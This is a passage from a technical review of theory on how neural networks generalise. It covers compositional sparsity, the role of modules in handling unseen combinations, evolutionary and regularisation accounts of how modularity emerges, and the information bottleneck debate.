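All these results require the task to have a suitable structure, and several recent papers argue that nearly every task of interest has it. Danhofer and colleagues call a function of d variables compositionally sparse if it is a composition of simpler functions, where each simpler function depends on at most a small, constant number of variables and the number of simpler functions grows at most polynomially with d. They prove that every function that can be computed efficiently, meaning in a number of steps polynomial in the size of the input, has this property.

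The proof follows the steps of a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, which reads and writes symbols on a tape. At each step, the new content of a cell depends only on a few nearby symbols and the machine's internal state, so a small circuit of logic gates with at most two or three inputs each can compute it. Joining the circuits for all the steps gives a polynomial number of gates, and each gate is one of the simpler functions. Poggio, who lists the language model GPT-5 as co-author, extends the argument to functions of real numbers by fixing the number of bits in the input and output, and replaces each gate with a small group of artificial neurons.

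The theorem is correct, but it applies to so many functions that it explains little about generalisation. Even the memorising network from the start of the report computes a compositionally sparse function, as long as its training set is not exponentially large, because a computer can compare a photograph with each stored one in turn, or trace a jagged line, in a reasonable number of steps. Compositional sparsity therefore can't distinguish a network that memorises from one that generalises.

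It doesn't make a function learnable in practice either. Danhofer and colleagues cite a 1986 result of Goldreich, Goldwasser and Micali, which assumes that one-way functions exist. These functions are easy to compute but hard to reverse, and much of cryptography depends on them. If they exist, no efficient algorithm can learn, from examples of inputs and outputs alone, every function that a polynomial-size circuit can compute. The obstacle is computing time, since a polynomial number of examples would be enough for a learner with unlimited time. We can show this by counting circuits as we counted networks above.

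Huang and colleagues' rate also gets worse with each level of composition, and a circuit that imitates a computer can have a great many levels. For 100 levels of functions with three inputs each, none of which magnifies errors, the formula gives a rate of n^(−1/1152), so halving the excess loss would take 2¹¹⁵² times as many examples. The results therefore give a useful guarantee for a short tree but not for a long computation, although Huang and colleagues present them as broadly applicable because every efficiently computable function is compositionally sparse.

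Danhofer and colleagues acknowledge much of this gap. They list as open questions which structures a learner can discover and whether gradient descent can discover them by itself. They point out that learning becomes feasible if each simple function has its own training set, and conjecture that this is why language models do better when they write out intermediate steps. But whoever supplies those training sets must already know how to decompose the task. A function can also have many decompositions, and Danhofer and colleagues leave open which of them a trained network would use.

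## When do modules let a network handle unseen combinations?

Suppose that an object has two attributes with two possible values each, and that a network trains on three of the four combinations. Write f(i, j) for the label when the first attribute has value i and the second has value j. An additive model assigns a number to each attribute value and adds the two numbers. Such a model has no freedom left on the fourth combination, because every additive function satisfies

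f(2,2) = f(1,2) + f(2,1) − f(1,1).

If the training labels are f(1,1) = 0, f(1,2) = 1 and f(2,1) = 1, the additive model predicts f(2,2) = 2. This is right if the label counts how many attributes have value 2. But the same three labels fit exclusive-or, which is 1 when exactly one attribute has value 2 and 0 otherwise. The true label is then 0, and the model is wrong.

More training examples from the same three combinations don't help predict the fourth, and neither does knowing that the network is modular. If we replace each label y by 1 − 2y, the training labels become 1, −1 and −1. A network that multiplies the outputs of its two modules instead of adding them then predicts (−1)(−1)/1 = 1 for the fourth combination, which is right for exclusive-or and wrong for the count. The adding and multiplying networks are equally modular, so a theorem about unseen combinations needs an assumption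 about how the parts combine.

### Knowing how the parts combine

Wiedemer, Mayilvahanan and colleagues (2023), in *Compositional Generalization from First Principles*, make this assumption explicit. They consider data of the form

f(z) = C(φ₁(z₁), …, φ_K(z_K)),

where zₖ describes one component, φₖ processes that component alone, and C combines the results. Their main example is an image of two simple figures, or sprites. Each zₖ lists a sprite's position, shape, size and colour, φₖ draws the sprite on its own canvas, and C lays one canvas over the other.

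They prove that if a network has this form, with the same C, and fits the training combinations perfectly, it also fits every new combination. The proof requires the functions to be smooth enough and three further conditions to hold. First, every value of every component must appear somewhere in training. Second, the training combinations must vary enough to reveal each component fully, since no network can learn to draw the part of a sprite that another sprite always hides. Third, the true and learned components must agree at one training point.

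The proof is easiest to follow when C is addition. If f(z) = φ₁(z₁) + φ₂(z₂), the slope of f with respect to z₁ is the slope of φ₁ and doesn't depend on z₂. The training data contain every value of z₁, so they determine the slope of φ₁ everywhere. Integration then gives φ₁ up to a constant, and the one point of agreement fixes that constant.

As with Salatiello's definition of a modular model, every function fits this form trivially, here because C can be f itself. A network with this C would give the right outputs before any training. The theorem is therefore informative only when C is simple and the components do most of the computation, as in the sprite images. Wiedemer and colleagues acknowledge that in language, for example, the rule for combining components is unknown and a network would have to learn it.

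They tested the theorem on 100,000 training images in which one sprite varied freely while the other was limited to one or two fixed settings. One network had a separate stream for each sprite and the correct rule for overlaying them. The other was a single undivided network with about as many parameters. On new images with the same restriction, the modular network had an R² of 0.957 and the undivided one 0.948, where 1 is perfect. Over all combinations of sprites, the modular network scored 0.951 and the undivided one −0.500, which is worse than always producing the average image. The undivided network was large enough for the task, since it scored 0.931 when trained on images sampled at random from all combinations.

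The modular network also failed when the sprites always overlapped heavily in training, scoring 0.589 on average. But another version scored 0.979 even though its overlay rule allowed transparency, which violates the conditions whatever the training set. The conditions are therefore sufficient but not necessary.

A network may be able to learn part of the rule of combination. Qian and colleagues studied functions of the form

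f(x₁, x₂) = χ[ψ₁(x₁) + ψ₂(x₂)],

where the outer function χ is also unknown. Exclusive-or has this form if χ(0) = 0, χ(1) = 1 and χ(2) = 0. The three training combinations never produce a sum of 2, so they leave χ(2) open. With continuous inputs, a new pair may produce a familiar sum. If ψ₁ and ψ₂ both square their input, for instance, the pair (3, 4) gives the same sum as (5, 0). When Qian and colleagues trained a modular network on a Gaussian function of two inputs, its modules did learn the two quadratic functions inside the Gaussian.

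### Which combinations must appear in training

In the sprite experiment, the network receives a full description of each component. Schug, Kobayashi and colleagues (2023), in *Discovering modular solutions that generalize compositionally*, studied a harder case, in which the learner doesn't know which components are present. One network, the teacher, generates the data, and another, the student, tries to match it. The teacher has M modules, each of which is a matrix of weights Θₘ. A task mixes a few of them into

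W = z₁Θ₁ + … + z_MΘ_M,

and W becomes the first layer of a small network that computes the answers. The student has the same design but never receives the mixing numbers z. It has to infer its own from examples of each task, including the new tasks at test time.

A student network can train on every module and still fail on unseen combinations. Suppose there are six modules, and the training tasks combine 1 with 2, 2 with 3, 4 with 5, and 5 with 6. The student can fit all of these tasks and still fail on a task that combines 1 with 6, because the hidden neurons have no fixed order. It may store modules 1 to 3 with the neurons in one order and modules 4 to 6 with the neurons in another. Each group works separately, but adding a matrix from one group to a matrix from the other adds together weights that belong to different neurons. If the training tasks also combine 3 with 4, the student has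 to use the same order for all six modules, and it can then handle any mixture of them.

The theorem requires that every module appears in training and that a chain of shared modules links all the training combinations. The student must also have exactly as many modules and hidden neurons as the teacher. Under these and some technical conditions, a student with zero training loss has zero loss on every mixture. For tasks that mix two modules, three random tasks per training pair are enough. A chain of 100 modules has 99 pairs and so needs 297 tasks, and a student that fits them can handle all 4,950 possible pairs and every larger mixture. But the theorem assumes unlimited data for each task, so it doesn't bound the number of examples. In the experiments, the amount of data needed seemed to grow unfavourably with the number of modules.

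The condition on size rules out a form of memorisation. A student with a module for every training task could use one per task and learn nothing about what the tasks share. In practice, a slightly oversized student did better because training could reach a lower loss. With all-or-nothing mixtures, performance fell once the student had more than eight times the teacher's hidden neurons or more than twice its modules. With continuous mixtures, the extra size did not hurt performance.

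Schug and colleagues also compared modular students with ANIL and MAML, two standard methods that adapt a single undivided network to each task. Only the modular students solved unseen combinations. But when the training tasks left out one module entirely, the modular students did worse than the undivided networks.

### When the features are fixed

The modular networks discussed so far had a suitable combination rule built in. In *When does compositional structure yield compositional generalization?*, Lippl and Stachenfeld (2024) studied what happens without one in kernel models, which are weighted sums of fixed features, as in Boopathy and colleagues' calculation. They assumed that the similarity of two inputs depends only on how many components they share, so a red circle is as similar to a blue circle as to a red square.

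On a pair of components (a, b) from the training set, such a model outputs f₁(a) + f₂(b) + f₁₂(a, b). The last term is specific to that pair and lets the model memorise any training labels, including those of exclusive-or. On an unseen pair this term is missing, so the output is always the sum f₁(a) + f₂(b), even if the training labels are not additive.

This makes some simple inferences impossible. Suppose A, B and C belong to one equivalence class, D, E and F belong to another, and the model has to determine whether two items are in the same class. Among the unseen pairs, it should give (A, C) and (D, F) positive scores and (A, F) and (D, C) negative scores. But the first two scores and the last two have the same sum, f₁(A) + f₂(C) + f₁(D) + f₂(F), which can't be both positive and negative.

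Even when the correct rule is a sum, the model may get it wrong through what Lippl and Stachenfeld call a memorisation leak. Suppose that each component has a value from −4 to 4, the label is the sum of the two values, and the training set contains every pair with at least one zero. Let S be the share of the representation that encodes each single component, so that 1 − 2S encodes the pair as a whole. Let p be the number of values that appear in training with every possible partner, which is 1 here because only zero does. On new pairs, the model outputs the correct sum multiplied by

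m = pS / (1 + (p − 2)S).

If S = 0.4, then m = 2/3, and the model's answer to 3 + 4 is about 4.7. The answer falls short because the features for whole pairs account for part of each label during training but contribute nothing on a new pair. This shortfall shrinks as coverage grows. In a larger task of the same kind, with twenty such values instead of one, m would be about 0.98.

Lippl and Stachenfeld then trained convolutional networks on pairs of handwritten digits, and two larger kinds of image network on pairs of photographs. On new pairs, the outputs were roughly proportional to the correct sums but too small, and they improved when training covered more combinations. In another task, a context signal indicated which of two features determined the answer. The networks did worse than chance on the hardest version, where the context signal alone predicted two thirds of the training answers.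 The theorem doesn't cover these networks, because they can change their features, but it predicted their errors well.

### Keeping the modules apart

In *On The Specialization of Neural Modules*, Jarvis, Klein and colleagues (2024) analysed a similar leak in deep linear networks. Each layer of such a network only multiplies its input by a matrix, but the features the network computes do change during training. In their smallest example, three two-valued features (size, shape and colour) give eight objects. The input contains these three features and a separate identity label for each object. One part of the output depends on the features, and the other is unique to each object.

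If the network used only the features to produce the first part of the output, three suitable objects would determine the answers for the other five. Three objects are suitable unless two of them are opposites in every feature. Three chosen at random are suitable 57 per cent of the time, and four are enough 91 per cent of the time. If the network used the identity labels instead, it would need all eight objects.

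Jarvis and colleagues prove that an undivided network trained by gradient descent always relies partly on the identity labels, even for the outputs that depend only on features. Giving each part of the output its own hidden neurons does not solve this, because both groups of neurons still receive the identity labels. Only a network that separates the inputs as well as the outputs computes those outputs from the features alone. They conclude that modularity is necessary for what they call systematicity.

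This is a strict standard, because any reliance on the identity labels counts as a failure. Suppose the network trains on four objects, any two of which differ in exactly two features, and the identity labels are as strong as the features. With very small initial weights, gradient descent gives each feature a weight of 4/5 in the corresponding output, and the identity labels supply the rest. On the four unseen objects, the network outputs 0.8 where the answer is 1 and −0.8 where it is −1, so it gets every sign right but still isn't systematic by this definition.

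Jarvis and colleagues also trained convolutional networks on images of three handwritten digits. The networks had to name each digit, using 30 outputs, and identify the full three-digit number, using 1,000. The digit outputs generalised poorly in an undivided network, but had almost no error on test images when the two sets of outputs had separate filters. This shows the benefit of separating a task that requires memorisation from one that doesn't. It doesn't test whether each digit needs its own module, because the digit outputs all used the same filters.

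### Modules that fail to specialise

A network with the right number of modules may still divide the work badly. Kawata and colleagues' guarantee for a mixture of experts relied on a special training procedure, but engineers usually train all the parts together on a single loss. Mittal, Bengio and Lajoie (2022), in *Is a Modular Architecture Enough?*, tested this approach on about 20,000 networks, with tasks that switch between 2 and 32 rules. In the simplest tasks, rule c gives the answer

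y = α_c x₁ + β_c x₂,

and the input states which rule applies. The modular networks had one module per rule and a learned router that weighted the modules' outputs. Every training step used fresh data, so a shortage of examples can't explain the results.

The modules did not specialise fully. Some did almost nothing while others handled several rules, and this became worse as the number of rules grew. The modular networks generally beat undivided ones, but often only by a small margin, and with few rules the undivided networks were sometimes better. Networks with the correct routing fixed in advance did best in most comparisons, especially when there were many rules. Even a router that received only the rule label did not match them. The modular networks could represent the correct assignment of rules to modules, but training did not find it. Mittal and colleagues tested generalisation with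 more widely spread inputs and longer sequences, so their results concern specialisation more than unseen combinations.

Success on unseen combinations doesn't prove that a network has learned the right parts either. Dimitriadis and Samothrakis (2025), in *Out-of-distribution generalisation is hard*, trained networks to move or rotate a coloured object on a grid. Shape, colour and action had two values each, and four of the eight combinations appeared in training. The hardest test used the one combination that differed from every training combination in at least two respects. In the movement task, a plain feedforward network, a convolutional network and a transformer (the design behind most language models) produced no fully correct images in this test.

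One of two networks that Dimitriadis and Samothrakis designed got every image right. It chose a column for each pixel and then a row within that column, a design suited to moving whole rows and columns together. It failed the same test in the rotation task, where this design doesn't help. Its perfect score therefore depended on a structure that its designers had built in for one of the two tasks. After inspecting the features inside their networks, Dimitriadis and Samothrakis concluded that a network can score almost perfectly on new combinations without learning features that it could recombine for other purposes.

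### Large networks without modules

Redhardt, Akram and Schug (2025) found in *Scaling can lead to compositional generalization* that ordinary networks can handle unseen combinations if they are large enough and train on enough tasks. The researchers used nearly the same kind of teacher as Schug and colleagues, but the learner was a plain, fully connected network that received a description of the task along with each input. In one set of experiments, each task combined up to 3 of 16 modules, which allows 696 combinations, not counting differences in the modules' strengths.

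On tasks held out from training, these networks reached an R² score of 1.00 when the description listed the modules and their strengths or was an instruction in words. The score was 0.97 when the description consisted of example inputs and outputs, and 0.95 when a nonlinear function had scrambled the list. Given enough training tasks, larger networks generalised better, although they could also memorise more. The number of training tasks needed for a score above 0.95 grew more slowly than the total number of tasks.

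These results disprove the claim that a network needs built-in modules to generalise compositionally, but the conditions on the training data still apply. Scores fell when a module was missing from training or appeared only rarely, and when the modules formed disconnected groups. Redhardt and colleagues prove that disconnected groups are a problem for every possible learner, because two different teachers can agree on all the training tasks and disagree on new ones, as counting and exclusive-or did in the opening example.

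Coverage also helps explain why the undivided network in the sprite experiment failed. Its training images varied one sprite at a time, whereas Redhardt and colleagues trained on a wide sample of combinations. *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?* reports a similar pattern in vision models, where the variety of combinations mattered more than the amount of data. Wider coverage led those models to represent concepts as parts that add together, a geometry that a later section examines.

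Redhardt and colleagues prove that a plain network can match such a teacher to within any error ε using on the order of 1/√ε + M neurons, whereas memorising every combination separately would take exponentially many. They suggest that training tends to reach the general solution because it is simpler, but they don't prove that gradient descent finds it. Their formal definition of compositional generalisation requires every parameter setting with the lowest training loss to succeed on all tasks. A network with enough capacity to memorise its training tasks can't meet this definition, so the high scores are evidence about which settings training finds.

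Networks without built-in modules might still develop modules during training. Redhardt and colleagues recovered the list of modules in a task from a weighted sum of a hidden layer's activations, with R² scores from 0.90 to 0.99. Recovery was more accurate in networks that generalised better. Some networks received the list directly and still failed to generalise, and in those the list was harder to recover from the deeper layers. But recovering two quantities separately doesn't show that separate parts of the network compute them, since the same weights may compute both.

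Direct searches for such parts have given mixed results. In *Break It Down*, Lepori, Serre and Pavlick (2023) used pruning to look for subnetworks in ordinary vision and language models. They often found a subnetwork that carried out a particular subtask and could be removed while the other subnetworks kept working. Csordás and colleagues found that the modules in typical networks tend not to support compositional solutions. Their tests included SCAN, a benchmark where a network turns commands such as "jump left twice" into sequences of actions. It is therefore still unclear whether Redhardt and colleagues' networks succeed because they have become functionally modular.

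Architecture still affects how much training a network needs. In the experiments of Redhardt and colleagues, transformers generalised from fewer training tasks than fully connected networks did. The modular sprite network of Wiedemer and colleagues needed even less coverage. It handled all combinations after training on images that varied one sprite at a time, but they had given it the correct rule for combining sprites.

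## Does training favour modular networks?

Many of the networks that handled new combinations well had suitable modules built in by their designers. For modularity to explain why ordinary networks generalise, training has to produce it. This isn't easy, because a task with a modular solution usually has far more non-modular ones. According to *An Analytically Solvable Model for Rapid Evolution of Modular Structure*, the non-modular solutions also usually perform better. Simulated evolution that starts with modules therefore tends to destroy them. There are so many possible new connections between modules that one almost always improves performance.

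### Goals that change

In 2005, Nadav Kashtan and Uri Alon proposed that modules evolve under "modularly varying goals", which keep changing but share the same subgoals. They tested this with an evolutionary algorithm, which copies networks with random mutations and keeps the copies that perform best. In one experiment, they evolved small logic circuits with four inputs, and the goal alternated between "x XOR y, and z XOR w" and "x XOR y, or z XOR w" (XOR is exclusive-or). In the other, they evolved small neural networks that received an image four pixels wide and two high, and the goal alternated between detecting an object on both sides of the image and detecting one on either side.

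The goal switched every 20 generations. Under a fixed goal the networks became tangled, but under alternating goals they developed one module for each side and a small final part that combined their outputs. When the goal switched, only the final part had to change. For example, suppose each module outputs 1 if it detects an object and −1 if it doesn't, and the final neuron outputs "yes" when the sum of the two outputs plus a constant b is at least zero. The network then requires both objects when b = −1 and only one when b = 1, so changing b is enough to switch between the goals.

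Members of the *Selection Theorems* project tried to replicate the neural-network experiment in 2022 and mostly failed. Their networks were non-modular under both fixed and alternating goals, across a wide range of mutation rates, population sizes and selection strategies. They used a simpler rule for choosing parents than the original experiment did, and they had not yet tried the logic circuits. But if the effect depends on details like these, it is unlikely to explain modularity in general.

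Other work also suggests that the effect is fragile. *Neural Modularity Helps Organisms Evolve to Learn New Skills* notes that it appears only at certain switching frequencies and can fail in other types of network. In *Mutation rules and the evolution of Sparseness and Modularity in Biological Systems*, modular goals led to modular structure when mutations multiplied a connection's strength by a random number, but not when they added a random number to it. Multiplication leaves a connection that is near zero close to zero, so weakened links between modules tend to stay weak.

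The project's members suggested that repeating the same switch had rewarded tangled networks fine-tuned to that switch. They proposed drawing goals at random from a large set with common subgoals and never using the same goal twice. They also acknowledged a simpler possibility, that their search could not find the modular solutions.

### A price on connections

Clune, Mouret and Lipson (2013), in *The evolutionary origins of modularity*, kept the goal fixed and penalised connections instead. They used the same eight-pixel task, with populations of 1,000 networks, 25,000 generations and 50 trials per condition. In one condition, selection depended only on the share of correct answers. In the other, it also favoured networks with a low connection cost (the sum of the squared connection lengths), but this cost affected selection only 25 per cent of the time.

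The median Q score was 0.42 with the connection cost and 0.18 without it. The most modular division of the network put the left and right inputs in separate modules in 56 per cent of trials with the cost and in none without it. The median network answered correctly for all 256 possible images with the cost, and for 98 per cent of them without it. When Clune and colleagues searched for good networks at many levels of cost and modularity, they found perfect ones throughout the range. Selection for performance alone therefore would not favour modular networks, but the perfect networks with the lowest connection cost were modular.

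They then took networks that had reached perfect performance on one goal and switched them to the other. When the goal changed from "both" to "either", networks with a connection cost adapted in a median of 3 generations, compared with 65 for those without. In the other direction, the medians were 12 and 222.5.

This is strong evidence that a connection cost can produce modules, but weaker evidence about what the modules do. The networks trained on all 256 images, so the experiment measured how fast they adapted, not how well they generalised to new images. The cost also stayed in place after the switch, and it had already produced networks with fewer neurons and connections. These networks had less to change, which could explain part of their faster adaptation. Finally, the cost raised Q even on a task that can't be divided, in which the network had to combine information from all eight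 pixels.

### What a selection theorem would have to state

A selection theorem describes the structures that a selection process will produce. A selection theorem for modularity would have to specify the tasks, the family of networks, the search procedure and a measure of modularity. It would also have to show that the search returns a network above a given level of modularity with at least a given probability.

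The *Selection Theorems* project began by defining a modular change of task. A change from one loss function to another is modular if some network does well on the first, another does well on the second, and the two differ only inside one module. A commenter objected that a large network may need only a tenth of its parameters to do well on a task. Any two tasks would then satisfy the definition, because we could change that tenth and leave the rest alone. The project's members accepted this objection.

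Even a repaired definition would establish only that suitable modular networks exist. The project's members argued that a search would select them because changing one module means searching fewer dimensions than changing a whole network. They later realised that some tangled network might need even fewer changes for a particular switch, so a theorem would have to show that the search rarely ends at such a network. A later section examines one proposed reason, that modular solutions occupy more parameter volume.

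### When separate neurons use less energy

In *Range, not Independence, Drives Modularity in Biologically Inspired Representations*, Dorrell, Hsu and colleagues (2024) proved a result about the best solution, not about how training searches for it. Their network encodes several quantities, called sources, in its neurons' activity and must recover the sources exactly. Each neuron's activity is a weighted sum of the sources plus a constant, and it can't be negative. The best solution has the lowest energy, defined as the average squared activity plus a penalty on squared weights. A solution is modular if each neuron responds to at most one source.

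Take two sources, s₁ and s₂, which might be an object's size and brightness relative to the average. Two possible codes are

modular: z₁ = s₁ + 1, z₂ = s₂ + 1

mixed: z₁ = (s₁ + s₂)/√2 + b, z₂ = (s₁ − s₂)/√2 + b.

The weight penalty is the same for both codes, so the code with the lower activity penalty has the lower total. Suppose the data consist of four equally common objects at the corners of a square, (1, 1), (1, −1), (−1, 1) and (−1, −1). The sum s₁ + s₂ can be as low as −2, so b has to be √2 to keep the activity from going negative. The total average squared activity is 4 for the modular code and 6 for the mixed one.

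Now suppose the four objects are (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1), so that an object with an extreme size always has average brightness. The lowest value of s₁ + s₂ is now −1, so b can fall to 1/√2. The modular code uses 3 units of energy and the mixed code uses 2. Each source has the same range as before, but the two never reach their extremes together, so the mixed code can use a smaller constant and less energy.

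The best code is modular if and only if a certain ellipse, calculated from the ranges and correlations of the sources, fits inside the smallest convex shape that contains all the data points. In both examples the ellipse is a circle of radius 1, which fits inside the square but not inside the diamond formed by the second set of objects.

The sources don't have to be independent for the best code to be modular. If (1, 1) and (−1, −1) each make up 45 per cent of the first dataset, and the other two corners make up the rest, the correlation between the sources is 0.8. The best code is still modular because all four corners occur. Dorrell and colleagues also built a dataset in which removing one point switched the best code from modular to mixed. In nonlinear networks that they trained with similar constraints, removing the corners reduced modularity much more than removing points from the middle.

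Modules help compositional generalisation most when the training data lack some combinations. But the theorem implies that if the missing combinations are extreme ones, the best code for those data may be mixed rather than modular. The theorem also describes only the best code, which training may not find. And because it requires exact recovery, an extreme combination matters just as much when it is very rare. Dorrell and colleagues found, however, that a network allowed to make small errors ignores very rare points.

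### Pathways that race

To find out which solutions training reaches, we have to follow the weights as they change. Saxe, Sodhani and Lewallen (2022) did this in *The Neural Race Reduction* for gated deep linear networks, in which each input switches some pathways on and others off.

Suppose a network must translate from any of ten input formats to any of ten output formats, which gives 100 routes. Each route could have its own hidden pathway, or all of them could share one. Both arrangements can reach zero training loss, but they learn at different speeds because the gradient for a set of weights sums the contributions from every route that uses them.

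Let M be the number of formats on each side and P the number of routes that share a hidden pathway. For one pattern in the data, let B₂ be the strength of the hidden weights and B₁ the strength of the input and output weights. When all routes appear in training, the equations are

τ dB₁/dt = (√P/M²) B₁B₂ (S − B₂B₁²D)

τ dB₂/dt = (P/M²) B₁² (S − B₂B₁²D).

S measures how strongly the pattern links inputs to outputs, D measures how much the inputs vary along it, and τ sets the time scale. The expression in brackets is the remaining error. With M = 10, P is 1 for separate pathways and 100 for a fully shared one. Sharing therefore multiplies the learning rate by 100 for the hidden weights and by 10 for the input and output weights.

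Growth also speeds up as the weights get larger. If all the weights start out equal and very small, the equations imply that the shared pathway starts growing rapidly about 24 times sooner than a separate one. Once the shared pathway has learned the pattern, the expression in brackets is zero, and no error is left to train the slower pathways.

Sharing helps the network generalise to routes it was not trained on. The input weights translate each format into a common code, and the output weights translate that code into any output format. A new route therefore works if its input and output formats have each appeared in training with other partners. In simulations with ten formats on each side, the shared pathway won reliably once training covered about 40 per cent of the routes. Saxe and colleagues found a similar threshold with transformed images and up to 10,000 routes. With large initial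 weights, the networks still fitted the training data but failed on new routes.

In this analysis the researchers specify the gates, so the network doesn't have to discover which pathways to switch on. Ordinary training can miss an opportunity to share, as it did when Csordás and colleagues' networks learned addition twice. The race also favours reuse, which is different from dividing a network into modules. In *Make Haste Slowly*, Jarvis, Klein and colleagues (2025) extended the theory to ordinary networks of neurons with a threshold. The networks had to report an object's properties, some of which depended on which of three contexts applied.

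Each context-dependent pathway was active in two contexts, whereas a strictly modular network would have a separate pathway for each. Each of these pathways produced outputs for all three contexts, and other pathways cancelled the resulting errors. This arrangement reduced the loss fastest, and neuron reuse increased with more contexts and more layers. *A Theory of Initialisation's Impact on Specialisation* (2025) finds that a network is more likely to specialise when the initial weights of the faster pathway are more imbalanced than those of the slower one, because the faster pathway can then finish learning before the slower one begins.

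### Does regularisation explain both?

Regularisation is a change to training that discourages some solutions, usually to improve generalisation. L1 regularisation penalises the sum of the weights' absolute values, L2 penalises the sum of their squares, and dropout switches off random neurons during training. *Regularization causes modularity causes generalization* argues that these methods improve generalisation by making networks modular.

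Whether the first half of this argument holds depends on the regularisation method. Qian and colleagues found that L2 regularisation did not produce modules on tasks where each output depends on one input. They attribute this to symmetry, because a rotation that mixes the signals of several neurons leaves the sum of squared weights unchanged. Dropout did produce modules, and so did a penalty on each neuron's squared activity multiplied by its squared outgoing weights. Shi, Ouyang and Qian (2026), in *Sparsity-driven emergence of functional modularity in multitask neural networks*, trained networks on five arithmetic tasks and measured how far the important weights served a single task. In the deepest block of hidden weights, the median score rose from 0.277 without regularisation to 0.883 with a strong L1 penalty. L2 again had a weaker effect.

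The second half, that modularity improves generalisation, is harder to establish, because regularisation could improve generalisation directly and produce modules as a side effect. Suppose we train 100 networks with regularisation and 100 without. Every regularised network has an error of 5 per cent and every unregularised network 10 per cent, whether or not it is modular. If 80 of the regularised networks and 20 of the unregularised ones are modular, the modular networks average 6 per cent error and the non-modular ones 9 per cent, even though modularity has no effect on error.

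Regularisation can reduce error without creating modules. Suppose a model has a single weight whose true value is 1, and noisy data give an unbiased estimate of it with a variance of 1. Halving the estimate reduces its expected squared error from 1 to 0.5, and a single weight can't be divided into modules. Modularity can also increase while generalisation gets worse. In small networks, Qian and colleagues found that stronger noise during training produced clearer modules but a higher test loss. The noise interfered with learning, so this doesn't show that the modules raised the loss.

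To separate the two explanations, we would have to control modularity and regularisation independently. We could train networks on a task with known parts, with and without an L1 penalty, under three kinds of wiring. The first allows all connections. The second allows only connections within modules that match the task. The third allows as many connections as the second, but scrambles them so that no modules can form. All networks would need enough connections to fit the training data. We would then compare their errors on new examples and new combinations of the parts, at equal training loss.

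| Wiring | Benefit of the penalty if it works through modularity | Benefit of the penalty if it works directly |
|---|---|---|
| All connections allowed | Large | Large |
| Fixed modules that match the task | Small, since the modules are already there | Large |
| Scrambled | Small, since modules can't form | Large |

Comparing the second and third kinds of wiring without the penalty would show whether modules help by themselves. The experimenter should also remove parts of the trained networks to check what each part does, because similar-looking modules can differ in how much they depend on each other. *Sparse Competition during Training For the Emergence of Specialized Modules* (2026) reports that sparse training produced modules that worked individually, while dense training with the same incentives produced specialists that relied on one another.

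Qian and colleagues' success with built-in modules is evidence that modules suited to the task help directly, but it doesn't establish that regularisation usually works by creating them. The most informative test would be to apply the penalty to networks with scrambled wiring, where a large benefit could not come from modularity.

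## Can abstraction be defined by the information a network keeps?

In the informal argument, modules help a network generalise because they pass on short summaries instead of everything they receive. Testing this requires a definition of a good summary. In *Towards a Mathematical Theory of Abstraction*, Millidge (2021) judges a summary, or abstraction, by how well we can use it to answer a chosen set of questions. Its leakiness is the average difference between the answers we get from the true system and those we get from the most random system that fits the summary. The summary "cube" has zero leakiness for questions about shape.

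Millidge's definition takes the true system as given, so it doesn't address learning from a limited number of examples. Researchers have tried to connect theorems about two other definitions to learning. Under the information bottleneck, a good summary reveals a lot about the label, and under the natural latent definition, it captures what separate parts of the data have in common.

### Bits about the input, bits about the label

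Let X be the input, Y the label and T a summary of the input, such as the activity of a hidden layer. The information bottleneck looks for the summary that minimises

I(X;T) − β I(T;Y),

where β sets how many bits about the input we will accept for one bit about the label. Suppose that the label is an object's shape, and that ten shapes and ten colours are equally common and independent. A summary that records only the shape has 3.32 bits of information about the photograph and 3.32 bits about the label. Adding the colour raises the first number to 6.64 and leaves the second unchanged. With β = 2, the objective is −3.32 for the shape alone, 0 for shape and colour together, and 0 for a summary that is always blank. The shape alone wins, as it should.

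*Deep Learning and the Information Bottleneck Principle* (2015) proposed analysing deep networks this way. In *Opening the Black Box of Deep Neural Networks via Information* (2017), Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby then claimed that ordinary training finds such summaries even though it doesn't explicitly optimise for them. They trained small networks on a yes-or-no task with 12 binary inputs, giving 4,096 possible input patterns. The neurons used the tanh function, whose output levels off at −1 and 1. To measure information, they divided each neuron's output range into 30 equal bins and recorded only which bin the output fell in.

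Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby saw two phases in training. The layers gained information about the label in the first few hundred passes through the training data, then lost information about the input over a much longer second phase. The second phase began at around 350 passes, when the average gradient became small compared with its random variation from batch to batch. They argued that this randomness makes the weights diffuse, which erases unneeded detail about the input, and they believed that this erasure largely explains why deep networks don't overfit.

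Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby's own results already contained an exception. When they trained networks on only 5 per cent of the patterns, the second phase also removed a good deal of information about the label, and they attributed most of the overfitting to compression.

### Compression that comes from the bins

In *On the information bottleneck theory of deep learning*, Saxe, Bansal and colleagues (2019) repeated the experiment with ReLUs, neurons whose output is zero up to a threshold and then rises linearly. The ReLU layers showed no compression phase, but the networks still generalised well.

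A network with one hidden neuron shows why tanh and ReLU neurons differ. Let the input X follow a standard normal distribution and let the neuron output tanh(wX). When w = 1, the outputs spread almost evenly over the 30 bins, and the bin carries about 4.9 bits of information about the input. When w = 1,000, nearly every output lies in the first or last bin, so the bin carries about 1.02 bits, little more than the sign of X. Weights usually grow during training, so the measured information eventually falls. With a ReLU, half of the inputs give zero, but the others spread over more bins of a fixed width as w grows, so the measured information rises.

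The apparent compression therefore depends on how we choose the bins. When Saxe and colleagues spaced the bins evenly in the neuron's input instead of its output, most layers of the tanh network no longer showed compression. When they used the computer's full precision, the information in most layers stayed at 12 bits, which is exactly enough to identify one of 4,096 patterns.

They also tested whether randomness between batches causes the compression. Training on the whole dataset at every step removes this randomness, but tanh networks compressed just as much. The theoretical argument also rests on a confusion between two kinds of randomness. Diffusion might make the final weights unpredictable from one training run to the next, but this doesn't imply that the activity in any one trained network leaves the input uncertain.

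Finally, Saxe and colleagues found that some tanh networks compressed and generalised, while others, trained on 30 per cent of the data, compressed and overfitted. Among networks that did not compress, some generalised and some did not. Compression is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for generalisation, though it may sometimes help.

One of their experiments shows something closer to abstraction. A linear network received 30 inputs that mattered for the task and 70 that contained only noise. Its information about the 70 noise inputs rose and then fell, while the network was still learning from the other 30. Its total information about the input did not fall, so measuring only the total would miss that the network was learning to ignore the noise.

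According to *Information Bottleneck* (2021), a response to the critique claimed that its estimates of mutual information were incorrect, and presented a ReLU network that did go through both phases. In *Adaptive Estimators Show Information Compression in Deep Neural Networks* (2019), Chelombiev, Houghton and O'Donnell used bins that adapt to the range of activity and found compression in networks whose neurons don't level off. The amount varied widely with the initial weights, and only compression in the last layer was positively correlated with generalisation. So compression occurs in a wider range of networks than Saxe and colleagues found, but its link to generalisation looks weaker than Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby supposed.

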